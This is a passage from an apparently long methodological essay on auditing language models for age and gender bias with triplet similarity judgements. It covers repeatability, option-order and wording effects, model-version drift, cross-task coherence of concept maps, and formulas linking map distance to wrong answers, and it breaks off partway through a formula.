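The audit's first premise is that a model's judgements stay similar when the auditor repeats the questions or rewords them slightly. A male lean of 0.70 for "adult" means little if it drops to 0.10 in either case. A model can be stable in one respect but not in another, so an auditor should test separately each thing that could change the answers.

| What changes | Example | Statistic |
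|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ask twice whether a bride is more similar to a widow or a girl | Share of answers that differ between runs |
| Order of the options | "A widow or a girl" becomes "a girl or a widow" | Share of triplets on which the chosen word changes |
| Wording | "More similar to" becomes "more like" | Agreement between wordings minus agreement between repeats |
| Reference item | "Bride" is nearer to "widow", "widow" to "girl", and "girl" to "bride" | Share of groups of three words that form such a cycle |
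| Model version | Ask the model's next release the same questions | Procrustes R² between the versions' maps, compared with R² between two maps of one version |

### Repeating the question

Models differ widely in how repeatable their answers are. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rank 140 moral statements by priority, ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. Software then sorted each ranking into nine columns of fixed sizes, a format that psychologists call a Q-sort. At temperature 0, the average correlation between two sorts from the same model was 1.00 for Qwen3-32B and 0.47 for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's average was almost the same at temperature 0.7 (0.48), so temperature doesn't explain its low repeatability.

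A single choice between two words should be more repeatable than a ranking of 140 statements, in which one early difference can affect everything after it. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) reports that JEV, a system it compares with language models, picked the same winner in 98.6% of 493 repeated comparisons. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), three language models answered two survey questions in the role of 340 different people, ten times each. Reliability was at least 0.97 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, but 0.60 and 0.77 for GPT-5.4-mini. This statistic compares the differences between the simulated people with the differences between repeats, so it would be lower if the people were more alike.

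An auditor still needs this test when the temperature is set to 0. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, points out that answers can still vary because of rounding in the computer's arithmetic, changes in the provider's infrastructure and unannounced updates to the model. Some research software also stores a model's answer and returns it whenever the same question comes up, which would make any model look perfectly repeatable. Lin advises switching such storage off.

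A model's answers can be repeatable without being human-like. Zheng and colleagues found three main viewpoints among 35 people who sorted the same statements, then correlated each model's average priorities with the closest viewpoint. Across the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33.

They also compared how models and people relate the statements to one another. GPT-5.1 resembled people more than the very repeatable Gemini 2.5 Pro did (0.37 against 0.07). This comparison is weaker evidence because it infers a model's structure from how its ten sorts vary, and when they hardly vary there is little except noise to analyse. It gave no result for Qwen3-32B. We therefore can't conclude that repeatable models are less human-like.

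### Swapping the options

*Cat, Rat, Meow* tests the effect of option order most directly, because its task was triplet judgement. The order of the two options had a large effect only on the smaller Qwen models. Testing only one order can overstate how closely a model matches human judgements. In the original dataset, the word that most people chose came first in 70% of the triplets, so a model that always picked the first word would have matched the majority choice 70% of the time, but only 30% of the time with the order reversed. All the models tested were small by current standards, and no published study seems to report how often larger models change their triplet judgements about people when the options are swapped.

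Results from other kinds of comparison vary widely:

- JEV changed its choice on 8.8% of pairs in one political science dataset and 8.5% in another. It leaned towards the second option in one dataset and hardly leaned either way in the other.
- *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalyses experiments in which models chose between texts by people and texts by models. Position decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, depending on the run, with a median of 40%.
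- In *CCD-Bench* (2025), 17 models chose among ten responses to dilemmas, each response reflecting the values of a different cultural region. The paper calls the effect of position negligible. Even so, the response for one region won 15.6% of its selections from the first position, when an even spread would give 10%.

The auditor has to count changed judgements triplet by triplet, because averages can hide them. *QFrBLiMa* (2026) tested whether eight models could recognise regional features of Quebec French in pairs of sentences. Three of the models mostly chose whichever sentence came first. Their accuracy was still nearly the same in both orders, because about as many answers changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right when the order was reversed.

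Unstable single answers don't necessarily make the overall measurement unstable. JEV's answers in the two orders produced scales that correlated at 0.98, even though about one choice in eleven changed. A map might be similarly stable, because most random triplets are easy and the errors on close ones partly cancel. But the comparisons that matter most to an audit, such as whether "adult" is more like "man" or "woman", may well be among the close ones.

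Some effects of order are not errors. *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models* (2024) tests whether models show the asymmetry that Tversky described in people's comparisons of countries. In a triplet question, exchanging the reference item with an option might also reasonably change the answer, because the two play different roles, whereas swapping the two options changes no item's role.

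### How a preference for the first option distorts a map

Suppose a model has no preference between "man" and "woman" as the word more similar to "adult", but coming first multiplies a word's odds by 3. The auditor lists the options alphabetically, which puts "man" before "woman", "boy" before "girl" and "grandfather" before "grandmother". The model then chooses "man" 75% of the time. Under the crowd kernel, with $\mu$ close to zero, this preference puts "adult" 1.73 times as far from "woman" as from "man". If "adult" lies on the line between them, its male lean is

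$$M = \frac{1.73^2 - 1^2}{(1 + 1.73)^2} = 0.27$$

The lean comes entirely from listing the words in alphabetical order. Other triplets also affect the position of "adult", but the same listing would push it towards "boy" and "grandfather" as well.

Asking in both orders removes the male lean. The odds of "man" are 3 when it comes first and 1/3 when it comes second, so their geometric mean is 1.

Now suppose the model does prefer "man", with a probability of 60%, or odds of 1.5. The odds become 4.5 in one order and 0.5 in the other, and their geometric mean is again 1.5, so an auditor who can read the probabilities recovers the preference exactly. An auditor who sees only the most likely answer gets "man" in the first order and "woman" in the second, and records a tie. In this example, every preference weaker than 75% would be recorded as a tie, and the map would show less bias than the model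 has.

*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) makes the same point with a general model of position bias. Asking once in each order and averaging the answers works only if the underlying preference is strong enough to overcome the bias, and otherwise gives results no better than chance. The paper suggests sampling both orders repeatedly. That can't help if the model gives the same answer every time, so the auditor would need a temperature above 0.

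Some evidence suggests that a model often has a real preference even when its answer changes with the order of the options. *Tampered ML* (2026) had models choose between an original piece of machine-learning research and a copy with a planted flaw. When a model chose correctly in only one order, a second model checked whether the stated reason identified the flaw. For the more capable models, the reason did so in over 86% of cases. Scoring these answers as ties would have treated them as lucky guesses, which they mostly were not. However, this task had a right answer, unlike a question about brides and widows.

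Averaging also fails if the effect of position depends on the word. Suppose the model has no preference, but coming first multiplies the odds of "man" by 3 and those of "woman" by only 1.5. The odds of "man" are then 3 when it comes first and 0.67 when it comes second, and their geometric mean of 1.41 looks like a 59% preference for "man". With only two orders, the auditor can't distinguish this from a real preference. Position effects that vary from question to question, as JEV's did, are less of a problem, because they cancel as long as they are equal for the two options in each question.

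### Rewording the question

The best recent evidence on how wording affects judgements comes from language models acting as judges of other text. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) gave 25 models 880 items under two wordings each, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" It also repeated the same wording to measure how often each model's answers changed anyway. The table shows how much lower agreement was when the wording changed than when it stayed the same.

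| Task | Type of answer | Extra loss of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| How coherent is a summary? | Rating from 1 to 5 | 18.1 percentage points |
| Is a statement correct? | Yes or no | 5.7 |
| Which response is better? | Choice of two | 4.5 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | Choice of two | 3.4 |

Ratings were the least stable, partly because a five-point scale allows more ways to disagree. But coherence lost the most agreement even when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced its scale to two categories. This supports using comparisons in an audit.

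The comparison with repeats matters because a very noisy model can look insensitive to wording. If two runs of the same prompt agree only 60% of the time, a new wording can't lower agreement much further. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore left out results where a model's repeated runs agreed less than 90% of the time.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a far larger effect. They gave five models five versions of each judging prompt, at a temperature close to 0. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the prompt stayed the same, but averaged 0.40 across the versions. Human annotators given the reworded instructions reached 0.80.

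Some of the difference between the two studies arises because kappa corrects for chance and a percentage does not. The prompts also differ. Subasic and colleagues used mostly ratings and yes-or-no questions, and their prompt versions varied more, for example in the role they gave the model. They asked in one prompt whether a response is "understandable" and in another whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response could be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so some of the disagreement may be reasonable.

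Judging quality also differs from judging similarity. A statement is either correct or not, so two wordings of the question should have the same answer. A triplet question deliberately leaves the criterion open, so a small change in wording might suggest a different one. For example, "closer in meaning to a bride" may favour "widow", while "more like a bride" may suggest youth and favour "girl". However, triplet questions are short and have only two possible answers, like the tasks on which Bellibatlu and colleagues found the smallest effects.

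*Cat, Rat, Meow* tried three versions of a triplet prompt, but they differed only in their instructions about format, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of a prompt's meaning. The shortest version had no such instructions, and most models scored close to zero on it because the software rejected answers such as full sentences. An auditor should check for rejected answers before concluding that a new wording changed a model's judgements.

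### Contradictory answers

The fourth test counts cycles like the one between "bride", "widow" and "girl". Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of groups. Suppose instead that each answer has the same small probability $q$ of being an error. Two runs then disagree on a share $2q(1-q)$ of the questions, and cycles appear in half that share of the groups, $q(1-q)$. If 10% of a model's answers change between runs, noise should cause cycles in about 5% of groups. A rate of 15% would suggest that the model changes its criterion with the reference item. Real questions vary in difficulty, so a simulation based on the model's own answer probabilities would give a better benchmark.

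A model can produce few cycles without judging similarity. Suppose a model always picks the first option, and an auditor lists the options alphabetically. The model will judge "bride" more like "girl" than "widow", "girl" more like "bride" than "widow", and "widow" more like "bride" than "girl". These answers are consistent with each other, and so are its answers about every other group of words. Its map would put "adult" and other words from early in the alphabet near the centre and "youth" near the edge. The auditor would discover the problem only by swapping the order of the options.

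### New versions of the model

Providers replace their models often, and a map of one version may not describe the next. Zheng and colleagues found that repeatability at temperature 0 rose from 0.47 for GPT-5.1 to 0.73 for GPT-5.2. Among DeepSeek's models, it rose from 0.60 for V3 to 0.86 for V3.1, then fell to 0.79 for V3.2. So an auditor can't assume that a new version is as reliable as the old one.

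The judgements themselves can also change, and how much depends on the task. Subasic and colleagues had GPT-4o and the later GPT-5.1 judge the same 400 examples. Agreement between the two models, again corrected for chance, was 0.82 on questions with objective answers, 0.68 on the quality of dialogue and 0.25 on the quality of summaries. Similarity between kinds of people has no objective answer, so agreement on it may be closer to the levels for dialogue and summaries.

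A model can change while its name stays the same. Lin cites research that found GPT-4's performance differed substantially between its March and June 2023 versions. The auditor should request a specific dated version where the provider offers one, and record when each answer arrived. Repeating a few hundred of the triplets at the end of data collection would help show whether the model had changed.

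### Three questionnaires given to 17 models

Jung and colleagues' evaluation of psychological tests gives a reason to keep testing after a model's answers look stable. Besides the questionnaire on sexism, they gave the models one on racism and one on morality, running each five times. They then changed the questions in three ways.

For the reworded statements, the human comparison came from 150 Americans who answered both versions. This standard was lenient because a model failed only if its consistency was low enough to be an outlier among people. Changing the punctuation after "Your answer" had a modest effect, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers.

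Reversing the answer scale, so that it ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", changed many more answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on racism. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on sexism, which is about what unrelated answers would produce on a scale with five or six options. A triplet has only two options, so unrelated answers would match half the time, and 50% agreement would not be evidence of partial stability.

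The tests did seem valid when Jung and colleagues compared them with each other. Sexism scores correlated with racism scores at 0.47, and the part of the sexism test that portrays women as needing protection correlated with respect for authority at 0.43. Hostile sexism correlated with concern for fairness at −0.37. The researchers had expected all three relationships from studies of people. But the evidence is thin because the sample was only 17 models. Even if the models were independent, a 95% interval for the correlation of 0.47 would run from about 0 to 0.8.

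The scores failed to predict what the models did in realistic tasks. For racism, Jung and colleagues asked the models for advice on where to live in large American cities, changing only whether the user was white or Black. Models with lower racism scores tended to show more racial bias in the neighbourhoods they recommended. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and the correlations with their scores were weak or negative. Comparing questionnaires alone would have missed this. Stable triplet judgements could also fail to match behaviour in other tasks, so this needs a separate test.

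### Why 12,000 answers are not 49 people

Colón and colleagues collected 12,250 judgements from 49 people, who differ in upbringing, education and experience. The variation between them shows how much the map might change with another 49 people. An auditor could collect as many judgements from one model in an afternoon, but they would all come from the same trained system and usually from the same prompt. Their variation would show only how much the answers might change if the auditor gave the same model the same prompt again.

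Suppose the auditor asks whether "adult" is more like "man" or "woman" $N$ times, using $k$ different wordings equally often. Let $p$ be the average preference for "man" and $\tau$ the standard deviation of that preference between wordings. The standard error is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{k} + \frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

With 12,250 answers to one wording and a preference of 70%, the second term alone gives a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. But if the preference varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points, the true standard error is about 15 points, however often the auditor repeats the question. Asking 20 wordings 50 times each reduces it to about 3.7 points with only 1,000 answers. At temperature 0, all the repeats may be identical, and an interval that mistakenly treats them as answers from independent people then has zero width.

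Lin calls this error pseudoreplication and compares it to treating one person who reads 40 sentences as 40 readers. The simplest remedy is to average the answers from each independent source and analyse the averages. A multilevel model keeps more information. It estimates the variation within and between sources separately, and needs roughly 20 or more sources to do this well.

### What could play the part of participants

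The right source depends on the claim that the auditor wants to make.

**Models** are suitable participants when a study makes a claim about language models in general. Studdiford and colleagues treated each of their 77 models as one observation, and allowed for the fact that models from the same family tend to score alike. Ignoring this similarity can change a study's conclusions. The 25 models that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested came from only eight developers, one of which supplied seven. Grouping the models by developer made the standard errors 1.37 to 1.63 times larger, and two of the four effects of wording no longer clearly exceeded the threshold for practical importance. Bellibatlu and colleagues also cite an estimate that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about as much information as two independent votes. With fewer than five models, Lin advises describing the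 results without generalising from them.

**Personas** are descriptions of people whose role the model plays, like the 340 survey respondents mentioned earlier. They make the model's answers vary in a way that looks like differences between people, but the variation depends on which descriptions the researcher writes. A map of the answers would show how the model portrays people's judgements, which might differ from both the people's own maps and the model's usual one. Personas are especially awkward here because they usually state an age and a gender, such as "a 70-year-old woman", so the prompt already mentions both attributes that the audit is trying to detect.

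Comparing **prompt versions** works best for an audit of a single model. Each wording produces its own map and male lean, and the spread of the results shows how much the conclusion depends on the auditor's phrasing. But the auditor chose the wordings rather than sampling them at random, so the interval covers only the kinds of variation the auditor thought to include.

### Respondent or product of the prompt

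Researchers disagree more fundamentally about whether a model has stable characteristics for these methods to measure. Lin argues that researchers can study a model as a subject, provided they first validate the test on models. Under his procedure, the researcher starts by stating the intended claim, because a stronger claim needs more evidence. Before running any experiment, the researcher then tests the questions for repeatability, sensitivity to wording and relationships with other measures. Lin doesn't assume that models have beliefs or personalities, and advises naming a result after the behaviour observed. An auditor following this advice would report "similarity choices about words for women" rather than "the model's view of women".

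The opposing view is that the prompt produces the answers, so there is no respondent behind them to describe. Lin reports some of the best evidence for this view. In one experiment, GPT-4's accuracy on a test of reasoning about false beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. In another, models agreed both that they were introverts and that they were extroverts. Jung and colleagues worry that psychological tests encourage researchers to treat models as human-like, and recommend directly studying how models behave in realistic tasks.

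Zheng and colleagues' results for GPT-5.1 also fit this view. They reworded the sorting instructions and averaged three sorts for each version. The averages for different wordings correlated at 0.10. If wording made no difference, the correlation should have been about 0.73, given how well GPT-5.1's individual sorts agreed at temperature 0.

An auditor can partly settle this disagreement by measuring how much the model's answers change with the wording of the question. If ten wordings give male leans between 0.6 and 0.8, the auditor can reasonably attribute the lean to the model. If they range from −0.2 to 0.9, the lean depends on the wording, and the auditor has little reason to expect it in a loan application, whose prompt looks nothing like a triplet question. The small effects of wording on two-way choices suggest that the broad layout of a map could be fairly stable, but close comparisons,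 such as between "man" and "woman", are more doubtful. No one seems to have tested this with words for people.

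## Whether the judgements reflect one underlying organisation

The audit's second premise is that the triplet judgements reflect an organisation of concepts that the model also uses in other tasks. Consistent judgements are not enough to show this. For instance, a model might always compare people mainly by gender in triplet questions but mainly by age when it describes them. Its map would be stable but would apply only to triplet questions. The most direct test of the premise is cross-task coherence, the agreement between maps obtained from the same respondent by different tasks.

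### Tools and reptiles in three tasks

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues ran this test in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. Their 30 items were 15 tools, such as "anvil", and 15 reptiles and amphibians, such as "caiman". Belgian students had listed features of each item in Dutch, and four raters had checked which features applied to which items. Eighteen American crowdworkers answered triplet questions in English, and ten rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7.

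The three human maps agreed closely, although they came from different people, languages and countries. The maps from features and triplets shared 96% of their variance, those from features and ratings 84%, and those from triplets and ratings 72%.

Suresh and colleagues then gave the same tasks to GPT-3, an OpenAI model first released in 2020. The table shows how much variance GPT-3's maps explained in each human map.

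| GPT-3's map | Human feature map | Human triplet map | Human rating map |
|---|---|---|---|
| From features | 89% | 78% | 89% |
| From triplets | 82% | 80% | 69% |
| From ratings | 32% | 14% | 51% |

GPT-3's rating map also explained less than half the variance in its other two maps. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a language model may have no coherent conceptual core behind its answers and may organise concepts differently when the task changes.

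The paper's figures support triplets more than its conclusion does. It concludes that GPT-3's feature map matched people moderately well and its triplet map did not, yet the triplet map explained 69% to 82% of the variance in the human maps. It also concludes that GPT-3's feature and triplet maps did not cohere well with each other, but they shared 72% of their variance, as much as the human maps from triplets and ratings did. Most of the incoherence comes from the ratings.

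Ratings may simply have been a bad way to question GPT-3. Ten people rated every pair, while GPT-3 seems to have rated each pair once, and later models' ratings tend to cluster on a few values. Noise alone lowers the agreement between two maps. If the noise in the two tasks is independent, then roughly

$$R^2_{\text{observed}} = R^2_{\text{true}} \times r_1 \times r_2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations between repeated maps from each task. Suppose triplet maps repeat at 0.9 and rating maps at 0.6. Two tasks that measured exactly the same organisation would then share only 54% of their variance. Suresh and colleagues don't report these correlations for GPT-3, so nobody can tell how much of the disagreement was noise.

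Some of the other models they tested could barely do the tasks. FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, judged a shovel more similar to an alligator than to a spanner, and the map built from its ratings did not separate living things from tools. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made some models more coherent, but none were nearly as coherent as people.

### Agreement about easy distinctions

High agreement can also mislead, because tools and reptiles are so different. If the split between them accounts for 90% of the variance in each of two maps, the maps will share about 81% of their variance even if nothing else in them matches. GPT-3's triplet map could therefore explain 80% of the variance in the human map without matching any of the finer distinctions, such as those between snakes and lizards. Suresh and colleagues report that the arrangement within each category looked "very different"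 in GPT-3's triplet map.

GPT-3 did worst on structure within a category. This matters for the audit because all the audit's words belong to one category, people, so whether "adult" lies nearer to "man" or "woman" is a question about that kind of structure.

The feature task has its own weakness, because GPT-3 may have answered yes too often, which would blur the differences within each category. GPT-3 listed 580 features, then answered yes or no for each of the 17,400 combinations of item and feature. Its answers raised the share of combinations marked as true from under 5% to 45%. If half the features had belonged to reptiles and half to tools, giving every item all of its category's features would have marked only 50% as true.

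The comparison with people is also uneven, because each human map averages the answers of a group and so doesn't show whether any one person is coherent across tasks.

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, although researchers still cite the result. Current models are far more capable than GPT-3 and would surely make fewer mistakes like the one about the shovel, but their maps from different tasks might still disagree. Studdiford and colleagues used newer models but only one task, and they acknowledge that triplets capture "only one facet" of semantic knowledge.

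### Choices and hidden states

Another way to test the second premise is to compare a model's answers with its hidden states. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight open instruction-tuned models, 5,000 common English nouns and more than 17.5 million trials.

They used two tasks. In the forced-choice task, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. Each noun had 313 lists, which together included every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model saw one noun and produced five words of its own. It did this 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to the same responses. "Bride" and "groom", for example, would be similar if a model linked both to "church" and "ring".

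Schiekiera and colleagues took each noun's hidden-state vector from every layer after the initial token vectors and calculated how similar the nouns' vectors were. They then correlated these similarities with those from the two tasks and from three other sources: FastText's simple word vectors, the early language model BERT, and the average hidden-state similarities of the other seven models.

| Source of similarities | Average correlation with a model's hidden-state similarities |
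|---|---|
| Hidden states of the other models | 0.74 |
| Forced choice | 0.43 |
| FastText | 0.20 |
| Free association | 0.18 |
| BERT | 0.11 |

The choices therefore reveal something about the model's internal representations. They did better than FastText or BERT, using only the model's text output. But similarities from forced choices account for about 18% of the variance in hidden-state similarities (0.43 squared), and those from free association account for only 3%.

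The free association result doesn't prove that the task draws on a different organisation. Open answers range over so many words that two nouns often share few responses, and Schiekiera and colleagues think this explains the gap. They have released all the answers, so another researcher could correct for noise and compare the two tasks directly.

Fine detail was harder to recover than the broad layout. On average, one of a noun's five nearest neighbours in the hidden states was also among its five nearest in the forced-choice data, whereas about half of the five were also nearest neighbours in the other models' hidden states. Forced choices also matched hidden states better for common words (0.47) than for rarer ones (0.37), so a map's position for "debutante" may be weaker evidence about the model's internals than its position for "man".

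The forced-choice task resembles a triplet task, but it tests which words are related rather than which are similar, and it offers 16 options instead of two. Schiekiera and colleagues name triplets as a task for future work.

The closest evidence on triplets comes from *Cat, Rat, Meow*, in which the smallest Qwen model's hidden states matched people's majority choice far more often than its answers did. In the larger models, hidden states and answers matched it equally well. For Llama 3.1 8B, for example, both matched the majority on 82% of triplets.

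However, the answers and the hidden states can score equally while making different choices. If each departs from the majority on 18% of triplets, they could agree with each other on 64% to 100% of triplets. If their departures were unrelated, they would agree on about 70%. The paper doesn't report how often they agree, which any auditor with access to an open model could measure.

It is also unclear which hidden states an auditor should use. In *Cat, Rat, Meow*, the match with people varied across layers, and the pattern differed between model families. Schiekiera and colleagues found that forced choices best matched layers about 30% of the way through a model when the prompt focused on the noun itself, and about 72% of the way through when they averaged each noun's vectors over 50 ordinary sentences. A model contains many arrangements of the same words, and a map of its answers may resemble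 some more than others.

### Structure that all the models share

The highest correlation in the table, 0.74, was between how one of these models arranges nouns internally and how the seven other models do. An auditor could therefore predict a model's internal arrangement better from the insides of those other models than from the model's own answers to 1.6 million questions.

The comparison favours the other models somewhat, since hidden states contain much more detail than a list of choices. Schiekiera and colleagues therefore also measured how much the choices add to the other sources. FastText, BERT and the other models together explained an average of 57% of the variance in hidden-state similarities for new words, and adding the forced choices raised this by about two percentage points. The gain was much larger in a few cases, up to 16 points for Gemma 2 9B, but most of what the choices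 revealed was common to all the models.

Other researchers have found the same in models' answers. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) studies the properties that models associate with abstract concepts and reports that models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) reports that models agree more closely about what is typical of an emotion than different groups of people do.

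A male lean on one model's map may therefore reflect language models in general, or the text they learn from, more than that model in particular. It could still harm users, but an auditor who wants to attribute it to a particular developer's choices should map several other models with the same words and questions, and report how far this model differs from them.

### One core or a new arrangement for each prompt

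The evidence so far fits two accounts of how a model produces its answers. In the first, the model draws on a common core of conceptual knowledge for every task, as many researchers believe people do. In the second, it organises concepts afresh for each prompt. Suresh and colleagues favour the second account for language models, because a model computes each word's vector partly from the surrounding text. For example, "widow" has a different vector in a triplet question than in a loan application.

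Some evidence supports a single underlying organisation. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), one set of vectors from Llama 3 70B helped to predict people's similarity judgements, their categories and their ratings of particular features. This shows that the same vectors contain enough information for several tasks, but not that the model uses them for all of those tasks.

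*Too Categorical to be Human* comes closer to testing that. It had models appraise emotions by judging qualities of the situations behind them. When models compared two emotions directly, the distinguishing quality they gave closely matched the one that separated those emotions in their individual appraisals. The equivalent for an audit would be a model that gives age as the main difference between "bride" and "widow" and also separates them by age on its map.

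*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) supports the second account. In Gemma 2 models, the arrangement of hidden states depended on the kind of task in the prompt. The paper suggests that models learn a "toolkit" of separate mechanisms and that the prompt determines which ones they use.

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, take a position in between. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into five others that asked the model to consider, for example, the word's category or the feelings it evokes, and measured how each word's vector moved. No single direction accounted for more than 15% of the variation in the movements. If every word had moved the same way, the distances between words would have stayed the same.

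The movements were still systematic. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. The pattern of movements in one model also helped predict how other words moved in different models. Hu and colleagues conclude that concepts can shift with context yet remain stable because the relations among them stay consistent.

Their evidence for the second half of that conclusion is mostly about consistency between models. They compared how 23 base models arrange words under the same kind of prompt and found good agreement between most pairs. But an audit needs consistency between a triplet prompt and a decision prompt within one model. The arrangement of concepts could change in the same way in two models when the task changes, and a map from triplets would then be equally misleading about both.

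A map can be useful even if it depends on context, because people's judgements depend on context too. In *Grounding Text Embeddings in Stakeholder Associations*, Rystrøm, Burgos-Thorsen and colleagues (2026) had experts arrange policy statements on a canvas, 20 at a time, placing similar statements close together. They turned the arrangements into triplets and compared them with 32 embedding models, which convert each text into one fixed vector. The best models agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with each other, by 16 to 27 points on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement. This is a difference of about 8 to 13 percentage points in the share of matching triplets.

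Fixed vectors may not fully explain why the embedding models matched the experts less well, even though the experts could rethink their criteria for each set of statements. Rystrøm and colleagues also combined all the experts' arrangements into one fixed arrangement, and it matched the experts considerably better than any embedding model did, though it had the advantage of coming from the same judgements they tested it on. The result still suggests that one fixed arrangement can summarise judgements from changing contexts reasonably well, provided that the contexts don't change the criteria too much.

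### What each account predicts for the audit

| Test | Common core | Assembled for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Map the same words with triplets and with another task | The maps agree about as well as noise allows | The maps agree less than noise allows |
| Put a loan application before each triplet question | The map barely changes | The map shifts towards differences that seem relevant to loans |
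| Use distances to predict answers in another task | Predictions carry over to many tasks | Predictions work only for tasks that resemble triplets |

Both columns may be partly right. For example, a prompt might change only how much weight each difference gets, just as people may weight the same differences differently. The gender weight would then change with the task, but "adult" would still lean the same way. The varied movements that Hu and colleagues found suggest that hidden states change in more complicated ways than this, though many of those changes may not affect answers.

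An auditor can run the first test on any model, including one available only through a website. Yes-or-no questions about features are a good second task because they don't mention similarity. The model would first list features of all 35 words, so that the auditor doesn't choose the features, and then answer whether each feature applies to each word. With 300 features, that takes 10,500 questions. The auditor should add some clearly false features to check whether the model answers yes too readily, and repeat both tasks with different wordings to estimate the noise.

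Overall agreement between the two maps would not establish whether the judgements reflect one underlying organisation, because age could produce much of that agreement, just as the split between tools and reptiles could in maps of those categories. If age accounts for 80% of the variance in both maps, they will share about 64% of their variance even if they disagree completely about gender. The auditor should therefore also compare the maps after removing the age direction, and calculate the male lean and the youth gap separately on each. If "adult" leans male on the triplet map but not on an equally reliable feature map, the auditor has evidence of the lean only in triplet judgements and no good reason to expect it elsewhere.

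## How distance could predict wrong answers, and how to test it

The audit's third premise is that the organisation behind a model's triplet judgements also shapes its answers in other tasks. If so, the model should more often mix up kinds of people that lie close together on its map than kinds that lie far apart. Colón and colleagues found this pattern in patients' average errors. Testing for it on individual questions requires a formula that turns distances into a probability for each possible answer.

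### From distances to errors

Someone who falls ill after eating one kind of berry will tend to avoid similar kinds too. In 1987, Roger Shepard proposed as a universal law that this tendency to generalise falls exponentially with distance on a map of similarity. Shepard and Kannappan (1990) explain the exponential fall in *Connectionist Implementation of a Theory of Generalization*. The learner assumes that the harmful berry belongs to a region of harmful berries on the map, but doesn't know the region's location, size or shape. The less similar another berry is to the harmful one, the fewer of the possible regions would include it.

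To get from generalisation to multiple-choice answers, psychologists often add a rule from R. Duncan Luce. Each option has a strength, and the probability of choosing it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. If strength falls exponentially with distance, the probability of option $j$ is

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{-c\,d_j}}{\sum_k e^{-c\,d_k}}$$

where $d_j$ is the distance from the word in the question to option $j$, and $c$ is how steeply strength falls. A respondent with a high $c$ makes fine distinctions, and one with a $c$ of 0 guesses.

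In an invented example, the word is "bride" and the options are photographs of a woman in a white dress (distance 0.3), a girl (1.0), a man (1.5) and a boy (1.8).

| $c$ | Correct answers | Errors: girl | Errors: man | Errors: boy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72% | 64% | 23% | 13% |
| 1 | 49% | 49% | 29% | 22% |

Lowering $c$ produces more errors and spreads them more evenly across the foils. The odds of choosing a nearer foil over a further one are $e^{c\,\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their distances, so the odds become closer to even as $c$ falls. This reproduces the spread of errors that patients with severe disease made on the age-only trials.

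The formula's predictions can be tested because $c$ is its only adjustable number. An auditor can find the $c$ that matches a respondent's accuracy, and the formula then predicts how the errors will split. With the invented distances, an accuracy of 90%, like that of patients with mild disease, requires a $c$ of about 3.5 and gives an error split of 81/14/5. An accuracy of 59%, as in severe disease, requires a $c$ of about 1.4 and gives a split of 55/27/18.

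The spread of errors alone is weak evidence for the formula, because random guessing would also spread errors. Only the exact split distinguishes a lower $c$ from more guessing. Suppose patients with severe disease kept a $c$ of 3.5 but guessed on 48% of the questions. Their accuracy would also be 59%, but their errors would split 39/31/30.

The exponential shape is also disputed. Nosofsky (1988) reports that data from identification and categorisation experiments fitted a Gaussian curve instead, in which strength depends on the square of the distance. In the example, a Gaussian curve that gives 72% correct answers would split the errors 80/16/4, compared with 64/23/13 for the exponential, but the order of the foils is the same. An auditor should try both curves but put more trust in the order, since the distances depend on the formula the mapping algorithm used.

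Distance might not predict a capable model's wrong answers. According to Shepard and Kannappan, the theory predicts that as a learner finds out more about the region, generalisation comes to follow the actual probability of the consequence at each location. A model trained on millions of sentences containing "bride" has probably learned very well which people the word covers, and might reject the girl and the man equally firmly even though the girl is nearer. The theory therefore gives the most reason to expect an effect of distance when the respondent's knowledge is incomplete, as the patients' was.

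### What the formula covers

The formula applies directly to category confusions, because the word and all the options are points on the map. Applying it to stereotype-driven answers requires extra assumptions. Suppose a model reads a text about a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old that doesn't mention memory, and must say which person was forgetful. "Forgetful" is not on a map of age and gender words, so the auditor would have to add it and assume that the model picks whichever person is closer to it on the map.

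The right answer, that nobody can tell, has no place on the map at all. One solution is to give it a strength of its own, $u$:

$$P(j) = \frac{e^{-c\,d_j}}{u + \sum_k e^{-c\,d_k}}$$

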